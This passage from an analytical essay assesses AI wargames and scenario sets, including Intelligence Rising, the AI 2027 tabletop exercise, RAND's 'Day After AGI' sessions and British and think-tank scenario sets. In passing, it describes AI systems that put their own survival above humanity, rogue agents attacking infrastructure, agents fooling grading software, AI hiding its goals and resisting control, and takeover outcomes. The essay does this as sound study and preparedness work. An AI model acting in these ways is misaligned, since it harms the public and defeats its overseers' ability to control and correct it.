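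Better evidence ought to exist, because CSER, the Cambridge centre behind the game, describes surveys of players before and after the exercise on its web page *Intelligence Rising* and promises publications "shortly". The 2024 preprint cited an evaluation by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, and the journal version of February 2025 still described it as coming "in due course", but it does not appear to have come out since. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game in 2024. A job notice, *Senior Events Associate*, mentions exercises for decision-makers and a project with Google DeepMind called Science 2030, but gives no results.

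Until the evaluation appears, nobody outside the team can tell whether players learned to think about uncertainty or absorbed the designers' assumptions. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking it might be faster than they had expected. They later judged the game's pace surprisingly accurate. In 2020 they said they stressed this bias in every debrief, when players could also record disagreements. That is good practice, and it keeps the assumption visible. But the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, promise players dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

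Players have given the designers some corrections. For instance, the team added a separate way of modelling computing power because a participant asked for it.

### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. According to the project's *About Us*, the exercise begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team considers this the last point at which the scenario is anywhere near a robust prediction, because governments may then start to consider extreme measures.

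The AI safety researcher Steven Adler described one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, with roles including the American president, his chief of staff and a representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, a role that the teams in Intelligence Rising don't include. He rolled dice to set his character's values, which put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Its abilities then grew at the pace forecast in AI 2027, whether or not the other players agreed with that forecast.

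According to the AI Futures Project, most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war. The AI follows human intentions in only some games. Every game starts just after a theft and shortly before a predicted takeoff, so the cyberattacks and superintelligence are unsurprising. The differences in how governments respond are more informative, because the players decide the responses.

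The team held about 25 sessions before it published the story. By September 2025 the total was about 35, according to a funding page from AI Futures Project. Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Demand spread by word of mouth, and two people said the exercise led them to change their career paths. Their accounts show that a session can affect people strongly, but not whether it improved their judgement.

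A player's account of two later versions shows how much a single role can matter. In one, the American president was unusually competent and worried about AI, led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leadership had those qualities, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer allies, and could offer little to an American government that was willing to take the risk. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese players could have been bolder. With only one game of each kind, either explanation is possible, but more such comparisons could eventually separate the effects of the players' choices from those of the designers' assumptions.

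### From games to story and back

The exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, which now supplies the starting point and pace of further exercises. AI Futures Project's later story about a better outcome, *AI 2040*, also drew on tabletop exercises.

Playing out a scenario as a game can improve the story. A dozen people trying to outwit one another can find moves that a lone writer would miss, and the writer can use them in the next draft. The AI Futures Project says that the games informed its thinking, but it doesn't specify in its description of the exercise which events in AI 2027 came from players, so outsiders can't tell how much the games changed the story.

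The danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a stolen AI model would set off a crisis between America and China. She reads a story in which it does and treats it as evidence twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises her estimate to 67%. She then plays a game with the same result, gives it the same weight, and moves to 80%. If the game took its premises from the story, she should have stayed close to 67%, but the more realistic the game feels, the harder it is to notice the mistake.

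Intelligence Rising is only a partial check on AI 2027. Its facilitators hoped other teams would build similar games so that everyone could compare results, and both exercises produce theft, national rivalry and pressure to cut corners. But both begin with America and China racing to build very powerful AI, so their agreement is not evidence that such a race will happen.

The AI Futures Project also wants an online version that millions of people could play. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* suggests basing the game on the project's scenario and background research, with language models playing the other characters. Those models may well have AI 2027 in their training data, so the characters, as well as the rules, could reflect the scenario's assumptions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed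 countries with a border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games. An online game could help answer this if its designers randomly varied the starting conditions between players. For example, they could leave out the theft in half the games and see how many still end in war.

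## RAND's Day After AGI exercises for officials

Since spring 2025, RAND, where Herman Kahn began writing scenarios, has run short simulated AI emergencies for the American and, later, European officials who would have to manage a real one. It has published what the players wanted to know and what they wished they had prepared. Unlike Intelligence Rising, these exercises have no scores and no winner. The organisers exert influence mostly through the story they tell at the start of each turn.

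### Where the method came from

RAND developed the "Day After" format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which someone has used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or a non-aligned country, and teams must work out a policy response. RAND called the project "fundamentally exploratory". In *The Day After 2* (2026), the communication scholar Sean Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983.

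In 1995 RAND applied the format to attacks on computer networks. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries played through a conflict with Iran set around 2000. The organisers ran the exercise six times in about five months and revised it as they went. The AI exercises also rely on repeating a scenario with different groups.

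### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

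A subject expert briefs the committee on a crisis and answers questions. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, which is usually bad, and the committee advises the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it.

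The session takes two hours and requires no preparation. Smith and colleagues wanted to repeat it with many kinds of people, because nobody knows which experience will matter in an AI crisis. But 13 players sharing two hours have about nine minutes each, before subtracting time for briefings, which leaves little time to argue with the premise.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it compare the notes from several runs. The analysts sort the notes into issues the players were trying to settle, capabilities they wanted, and "playbooks", or response plans, that need to be written. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied, so a capability in the after-action report may be one that a player asked for or one that an analyst inferred.

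### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies can't tell who is responsible.

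A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, what the players wanted to do about China depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred approach to China |
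|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, if possible with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The players saw these approaches as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for close help with a rogue AI. Players in all four runs suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems, isolating data centres that might be infected and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

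A simple calculation with invented scores shows when such neutral measures are best. Suppose the committee thinks China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible. Acting on the right suspicion scores 10 and acting on the wrong one scores 0, while strengthening defences and waiting scores 6 either way. Acting on either suspicion scores 5 on average, so the committee should wait. If it could learn who was responsible first, it would score 10, so attribution would add 4 points. If wrongly confronting China scored −20 instead of 0, the committee should confront China only when it is at least 87% sure that China is responsible.

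Smith and colleagues put attribution on the agenda by leaving the attacker's identity blank and inviting players to discuss it, though they write that it "emerged" as a key need. The players themselves noticed how sharply the responses conflicted. That finding is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on how likely a rogue AI is. Someone who thinks the second turn is far-fetched can still accept that mistaking a criminal gang for the Chinese government would be disastrous.

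The players also questioned one of the organisers' options, shutting down digital systems. In every run, they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the companies that made them would cooperate, or what the shutdown would do to the economy. When they tried to decide what to shut down first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Officials are well placed to spot this kind of problem, which a forecaster writing alone might easily miss.

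Participants' ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also wanted expert advice on the AI's psychology because they had to guess its aims from its behaviour.

All four groups wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments in the second turn, but only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they needed. This supports the decision to run the scenario repeatedly. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing a particular problem, the chance that no group notices it is 75% with one run, about 32% with four, and about 6% with ten.

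The two groups that discussed the public agreed that the government would need to explain the danger, but disagreed about what people should do. Some players wanted something like wartime civil defence, with citizens perhaps destroying dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Members of the public did not take part, so the exercise did not test how ordinary people would respond to such instructions.

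### Who the players were

RAND describes the exercises as preparation for policymakers, but most of the people who played Robot Insurgency were analysts:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
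| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at the relevant level, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the other three runs, officials made up 6 of 39 players. The third run had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts.

This doesn't invalidate the findings that came up in every run, because the fourth group, made up entirely of current and former officials, reached them too. Findings from only one or two groups are harder to interpret because Smith and colleagues don't identify the groups, so a reader can't tell whether officials or analysts worried about the public. Comparing the third and fourth runs would have been especially useful, since the two groups played the same scenario but had almost entirely different backgrounds. RAND made small changes between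 runs, but these would matter less than the difference in players.

The officials were also unusually interested in AI. The organisers started with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added other agencies whose security work AGI might affect, people recommended by those already invited, and policymakers who had worked on AI in their own time or in earlier jobs. They wanted both technical and non-technical people, a mix that helps with learning. In a real emergency, though, the committee would consist of whoever held the posts at the time, and some of them might need most of the first hour to understand what an AI agent is.

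### What the players could not dispute

The scenario fixed when the crisis happened, what the rest of the world looked like and, in the second turn, what had caused the crisis. Players could argue about what to do in both turns, and about who was responsible in the first.

The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose this short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore a crisis that could happen soon. In their summary of Robot Insurgency, the attack comes even sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after the first sessions.

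The organisers also told the players to assume that technology, politics and international relations had barely changed, and that computer systems were about as vulnerable as before. This lets officials use what they know about their own agencies. If a group says the Treasury couldn't cope, it means the Treasury as it is now.

The exercise's near date and unchanged world are hard to reconcile. AI capable of spreading through the world's infrastructure would probably have caused smaller incidents first, and companies would have had some chance to use similar AI for defence. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September senators were holding a hearing about it. The exercise may be harder than reality in that its players get no early warning. It is still a reasonable test of a government that has ignored the warnings or had no time to act on them.

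In the second turn, the organisers confirm that rogue AI agents are responsible, so players who find this implausible have to set their doubts aside. Officials in a real crisis might see only weak evidence for it and have to decide whether to believe it. Smith and colleagues made this choice because they wanted to study both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, and thought one scenario could cover both. They accept that AGI is hypothetical, that experts disagree about its definition, and that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen. They included loss of control anyway because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

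Some of the research money came from donors long concerned about AI catastrophe, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The existence of rogue AI agents is a key assumption, but both the players and readers of the after-action report are likely to notice it.

The premise could be lost later, when someone repeats the recommendations without the story. A staff member might write in a briefing that "officials have identified a need for rules of engagement against autonomous AI", leaving out that the organisers had told those officials such an AI was attacking them. One way to guard against this is to check which recommendations still hold without the premise.

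Some of the measures would also be useful against Chinese hackers or a criminal gang: backup systems for finance, food and health care; secure communications; faster attribution; and a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure. A private channel for talking to China about rogue AI, rules of engagement and a psychological analysis of the AI depend much more on the exercise's premise. A budget official who doubts that AGI is near could still justify funding the first group.

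Smith and colleagues base the whole series on the assumption that American policy will probably develop more through crises than through rules made in advance, because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. This is plausible, but it focuses players on dealing with the aftermath. A committee that meets the day after an attack will naturally ask for better defences, and has less reason to ask whether companies should have built such agents in the first place. Backcasting gives players a chance to raise that question, but only some groups did the backcasting.

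RAND is fairly modest about what the exercises can show. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues use the exercises to explore how the parts of a policy problem fit together when nobody fully understands it. They call their findings an initial view and don't treat the list of capabilities as complete. They intend to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

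RAND asked players what capabilities they would like but didn't make them choose between them, so the exercises can't show which would be worth the money. A committee facing disaster will want nearly everything if it doesn't have to pay, and the groups asked for better AI analysis, backup systems, kill switches, secure communications and several new plans. RAND planned later runs in which players would already have some of these capabilities, or would criticise a playbook written in advance. If a group with rapid attribution still made poor decisions, that would be a reason to spend the money on something else.

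### Scenarios that left more open

By the time RAND published its first after-action report on these exercises in October 2025, its staff had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven. They differ in how much the organisers state as fact:

| Scenario | Runs in the after-action report | Stated as fact | Left to the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents carried out the attack | How to stop them and what they want |
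| Two Moonshots | 6 | China has decided to pursue AGI within 12 months, and an American company says it already has it | Whether either claim is credible and how much being first matters |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI has escaped and caused a pandemic | Whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals are exploiting a government-backed AI model | When this becomes a national crisis and how to treat the company |

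Two Moonshots gives players the most room to question the premise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how American intelligence agencies report a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI. Then a leading American company announces that its system has passed a test it says represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The facilitator doesn't confirm that the company is right, so players have to decide how far to believe it.

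The players' advice depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on how much they worried about AI's danger to humanity. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures or making relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about the danger were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

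This exercise exposed hidden assumptions better than Robot Insurgency did. A reader can see which belief led to which recommendation and ask whether the belief is sound. By contrast, Vice President Vance's answer about a pause didn't indicate how his view would change if he thought China was less likely to win. The exercise left open whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, but identified this as a question the government should study before a company makes such an announcement.

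Viral Uplift had 119 players, more than either of the other two exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these officials, analysts and subject experts handled a pandemic caused by an accidentally released virus while several governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The players' top request was for better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help with a natural outbreak. This recommendation was widely acceptable even though the players still disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely.

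### Different audiences

RAND has also run its exercises with people outside national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, and the paper's first main conclusion is that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

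These games include people whom the security exercises leave out, and newspaper readers worry more about unemployment than about who carried out a cyberattack. But RAND designed the scenarios to produce profound economic disruption, so the players' agreement about job losses is not independent evidence that AGI will cause them. RAND's summary opens by warning that disruption "could outpace every tool" the government has. This is closer to a judgement about how well the government could cope with today's tools if the scenario came true, though a journalist could easily report it as a forecast by 26 expert panels.

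Only officials took part in the European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND's European branch ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

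The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public backing and money. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The ministers had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would no longer stop the criminals.

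The officials spent much of their time deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a problem for the cyber agencies alone. They recommended agreeing on thresholds for a crisis beforehand. Restraining the company was also politically difficult, because the government would have to admit it had backed the wrong project and would hurt an industry it wanted to build. The officials' only information about the model's risks came from the developer, which had an interest in playing them down. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

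The American players in Two Moonshots often wanted to help AI companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, whereas the European players had to consider how to restrain one. The difference may come from the scenarios, because the Americans met a company asking for help and the Europeans met one whose product was helping criminals. A French cabinet might have been just as generous to a French company that claimed to have AGI. National attitudes could also play a part, with Americans worrying about losing to China and Europeans about regulation. RAND would have to give both groups the same scenario to separate the two effects.

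Players on both sides of the Atlantic, in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, wanted governments to be better at assessing AI systems. The European officials asked for technical capacity independent of the developer, whereas some players in Robot Insurgency suggested a partnership with AI companies, because much of the expertise is there. The crises were quite different, and the European players were different people, so this shared request is better supported than most of the findings. However, all three scenarios gave officials a technical question they couldn't answer, and the organisers used the same basic method. An exercise in which the government already had good technical advice might show that slow decision-making was the bigger obstacle.

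### Have the exercises changed anything?

RAND now says it has run hundreds of these simulations. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* describes them as a way to improve crisis decisions and readiness, but does not name a plan, budget or institution that changed as a result. Smith and colleagues likewise record what players wanted, but do not follow up on whether their agencies acted on it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* urges the government to prepare for contingencies such as loss of control, but this does not show that the government took the advice.

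The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the exercises had no effect. Governments keep many crisis plans secret, and an official who rewrites one has no reason to credit a two-hour game. A new plan wouldn't prove that the exercise caused it either, since RAND invited people already interested in AI. A better test would be to ask players' agencies about their plans before the exercise and again a year later, and compare them with agencies that had asked for a session but not yet had one.

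The early cyber exercises show how hard it is to credit an exercise with a policy change. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* recommended a coordinating office under the president, and in July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure. But the Secretary of Defense had created a board on information warfare in January 1995, the same month as RAND's first run, so the government was already paying attention to the issue. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman calling RAND's findings useful for a review that was already under way.

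A 1997 military exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, had a clearer effect. A National Security Agency team broke into the Defense Department's real networks. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, credits the exercise with leading directly to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise also informed the presidential commission's findings. A break-in at their own office was much harder for officials to dismiss than RAND's fictional conflict with Iran. An AI exercise could similarly test a premise that players would otherwise have to accept, for example by asking an agency to find and disconnect a harmless test agent on its own network.

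Exercises can also be used to persuade. The presidential commission held its own war game in January 1997, and Washington Technology (1997) reported that one aim was to win support from industry executives who feared new regulation. AI companies now have a similar interest in persuading Congress. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The planning mainly aims to educate members of Congress. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI told Curi that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable.

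Lawson regards the companies' exercises as useful fiction aimed at legislators. He accepts that governments need contingency plans and that researchers have made wargaming more rigorous. But he objects that journalists treat the exercise itself as evidence of the threat, because they assume such serious people must have a reason to worry. RAND differs from the companies in that it publishes its scenarios and doesn't sell AI, but its readers can make the same mistake. In 1996 the defence analyst John Pike told Nextgov that RAND's exercises carried weight because of the people who took part. That is a good reason to trust the participants' knowledge of government, but it gives readers little reason to believe the scenario.

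Lawson cites a later RAND exercise from the same period, *The Day After... in Cyberspace II*, published in 1996, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Three decades later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. An official who had prepared specifically for the war in the scenario would have spent money on the wrong danger, although RAND had not offered it as a forecast and some of the defences it recommended may have been worth building anyway.

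## Sets of alternative futures written for governments

Officials can test a plan against several futures so that they don't prepare for only one danger. The Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank), the British government's science office and RAND have written sets of AI futures for this purpose. These sets put several paths side by side, unlike *AI 2027*, which follows a single path that forks near the end. Readers can see that the premises might turn out differently, but the writers still decide which premises vary.

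### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, arranges them by whether AI takes over AI research and improves quickly or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools, and by whether a single developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has its own assumptions section, whereas many of the caveats to AI 2027 are in footnotes and expandable boxes.

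The Centre for Future Generations developed its five scenarios by first listing 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, according to its account of its methods. It cut these to nine that it thought were reasonably independent, dropping factors that mostly act through others, such as a global recession, and factors that mostly result from others, such as job losses. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on the most powerful AI.

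Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers to two questions removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team describes four such exclusions, which together would leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped similar futures into about ten stories, a step that relied almost entirely on judgement.

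Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from automation. But a government might race because it expects those gains, or because it expects its rival to race. Vice President Vance was already describing an arms race in May 2025.

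The team also left out futures in which companies publish the weights of very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered these futures plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set manageable. As a result, powerful open models always go badly in this set, which is important for an official deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. The team explains its choice in the methods section, so an official who reads only the stories probably won't know about it.

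Twenty outside experts commented on drafts, and some of their criticisms changed the stories. The team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. After some reviewers suggested a long stand-off instead, it wrote an ending for each outcome. Agreement between this project and AI 2027 is not independent evidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the reviewers and the team generally used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own.

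### The Plateau scenario

The slowest of the five scenarios, "Plateau", assumes that AI companies run out of good training data, so extra computing power achieves less and less. It also assumes that AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors stop paying for ever larger data centres.

In the story, companies train agents by trial and error in 2026, using software to mark the results. The agents often learn to fool the software, and each new field needs its own marking software. Developers also shrink existing models until they can run on phones. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times as much computing power as any public model has needed.

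In the ending called "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep using the tools they have. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and large organisations defend themselves against rising cybercrime. By 2029, AI is cheap and ordinary.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, matches FrontierAI's new agent and publishes its model's weights, with safeguards against harmful retraining. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards without making the model less capable. Criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online. Small businesses end up paying AI companies to protect them.

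The second ending contradicts some of the scenario's opening assumptions. Computing power is supposed to stop helping and reliable agents are supposed to remain out of reach, yet FrontierAI gets a reliable agent partly by using more computing power. Readers who expect the assumptions to hold in both endings will be confused.

Comparing the endings also doesn't show whether publishing the weights was the mistake. In the bad ending OmniAI builds a very capable agent and publishes its weights, while in the good ending nobody has such an agent. A third ending, in which OmniAI builds the same model but keeps it private, would isolate the effect of publishing. Without it, one official could conclude that governments should restrict open models, and another that they should hope for slow progress.

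### The British and RAND sets

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, began its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With the help of more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

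*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) updates the set and covers six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The office originally treated displacement as part of adoption, but separated the two in response to reviewers' comments. The Centre for Future Generations treats job losses as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The British approach would be more useful to a parent wondering what her daughter should study, because two futures with similar AI can have very different job markets.

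| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Safety and misuse | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Most harms contained | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | The same, with open models close behind the best | Widespread misuse | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Mostly secure, with shared international standards | Some losses, many new jobs |
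| Transformation Economy | The same | Generally safe | Large losses among office and professional workers |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI with concealed goals resists control | Widespread losses |

The stories leave out any response by the British government so that departments can try out their own and compare what each future would require. For example, a minister who plans to retrain office workers might need only a small scheme for a few sectors in Slow Burn. In Transformation Economy, she would need a far larger one, and it would be harder to fund because much of the profit from AI goes abroad.

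The office hopes departments will use the scenarios as a common baseline and work out what each one would mean for their own area. This is close to what Star had in mind. The office says departments have used the scenarios widely, but that doesn't establish whether any policy changed as a result.

RAND's eight futures extend further ahead and concern the balance of power between countries. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues sort them by how centralised AGI development is and by whether the outcome favours the United States. RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) highlights three of them, "Cold War 2", "The New '90s" and "The Corked Bottle".

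Governments might influence centralisation, but whether America benefits is a result. Sorting futures by this result helps an American official see which ones to avoid. It is less useful to a European official, whose country might do badly in some of the futures that favour the United States. The Finnish administrators faced a similar problem when researchers compared land-use policies by whether reindeer herding would survive.

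### What stays the same in every future

The best argument for a set is that a reader who has seen five futures is unlikely to think the writers know which one is coming. She can also check which of her conclusions hold in all five. But people who hear about the set second-hand may see only one of its stories. RCP8.5 was one of four climate pathways, and people still called it business as usual. A journalist could likewise present Take-Off as the expected future and never mention Slow Burn.

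Readers may find it harder to notice a premise shared by every scenario in a set than a premise in a single scenario. They know that everything in a single scenario could have gone differently, but after reading five, they may assume that the writers varied whatever was in doubt and that the rest is settled.

In the British set, for example, more capable AI generally leads to wider adoption. Many economists would question this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes "economic skeptics" who may accept that AGI could come soon but expect it to change the economy slowly, because of regulation, the cost of reorganising businesses and public opposition. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. None of the five British futures combines AI that outperforms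 experts with slow adoption. The office acknowledges this possibility in its list of limitations, but a department that works only from the summaries could miss it.

Five stories also can't show the separate effects of six uncertainties, because changing each one in turn from a common starting point takes seven. In the British set, AI that beats experts appears only in Take-Off, together with misaligned systems and an arms race. A minister can't tell from this whether such AI would still be dangerous if countries cooperated.

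"Slow" also means different things in different sets. In Plateau, which belongs to an older set, progress has flattened by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling every three months. The office's own slowdown comes after 2028, and even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. An official who used the older set to prepare for "slow progress" would be preparing for much weaker AI.

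### Whether to give probabilities

Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the Government Office for Science gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Centre considered including them but wanted readers to focus on the decisions that might lead to each future. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios.

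As with AI 2027, the probability that everything in Slow Burn happens would be tiny and not very useful. But the office also groups its scenarios into three broad trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. These hardly overlap, and forecasters could reasonably assign them probabilities.

When futures are presented without probabilities, readers may treat them as equally likely, but the result depends on whether they count scenarios or trajectories. Of the five British scenarios, two belong to the slower trajectory, two to the middle one and one to takeoff. Takeoff is therefore 20% likely if each scenario gets the same weight and 33% likely if each trajectory does.

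The difference can decide whether a precaution looks worthwhile. Suppose one costs £200 million and would prevent £800 million of damage in a takeoff but do nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of takeoff is above 25%. An official who counts scenarios will therefore reject it and one who counts trajectories will buy it, although neither has learned anything about AI by counting. It would be better to calculate the 25% first, then ask forecasters whether takeoff is more or less likely than that.

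Both organisations make some judgements about likelihood anyway. One of the think tank's main takeaways is that futures without disruption are unlikely. The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. This suggests that it considers Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete, less likely than giving it the same space as the others implies. Stating this next to the scenario would help readers, who otherwise have to work it out themselves.

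### From possible worlds to things a state can do

*AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, recommends that governments prepare for the full range of AI futures. This is sensible, but a department can't budget for all of them.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) argued that the British scenarios explore possible worlds without focusing on what a government must be able to do in them, and that ranking risks by likelihood is a poor alternative. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

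Their remedy comes from defence and emergency planning. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is. Mengesha and colleagues want to ask such questions about many scenarios and look for capabilities that are useful across them.

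One set of scenarios starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each kind has three yes-or-no variables, and the aim is to find a scenario that matches each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the variables are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

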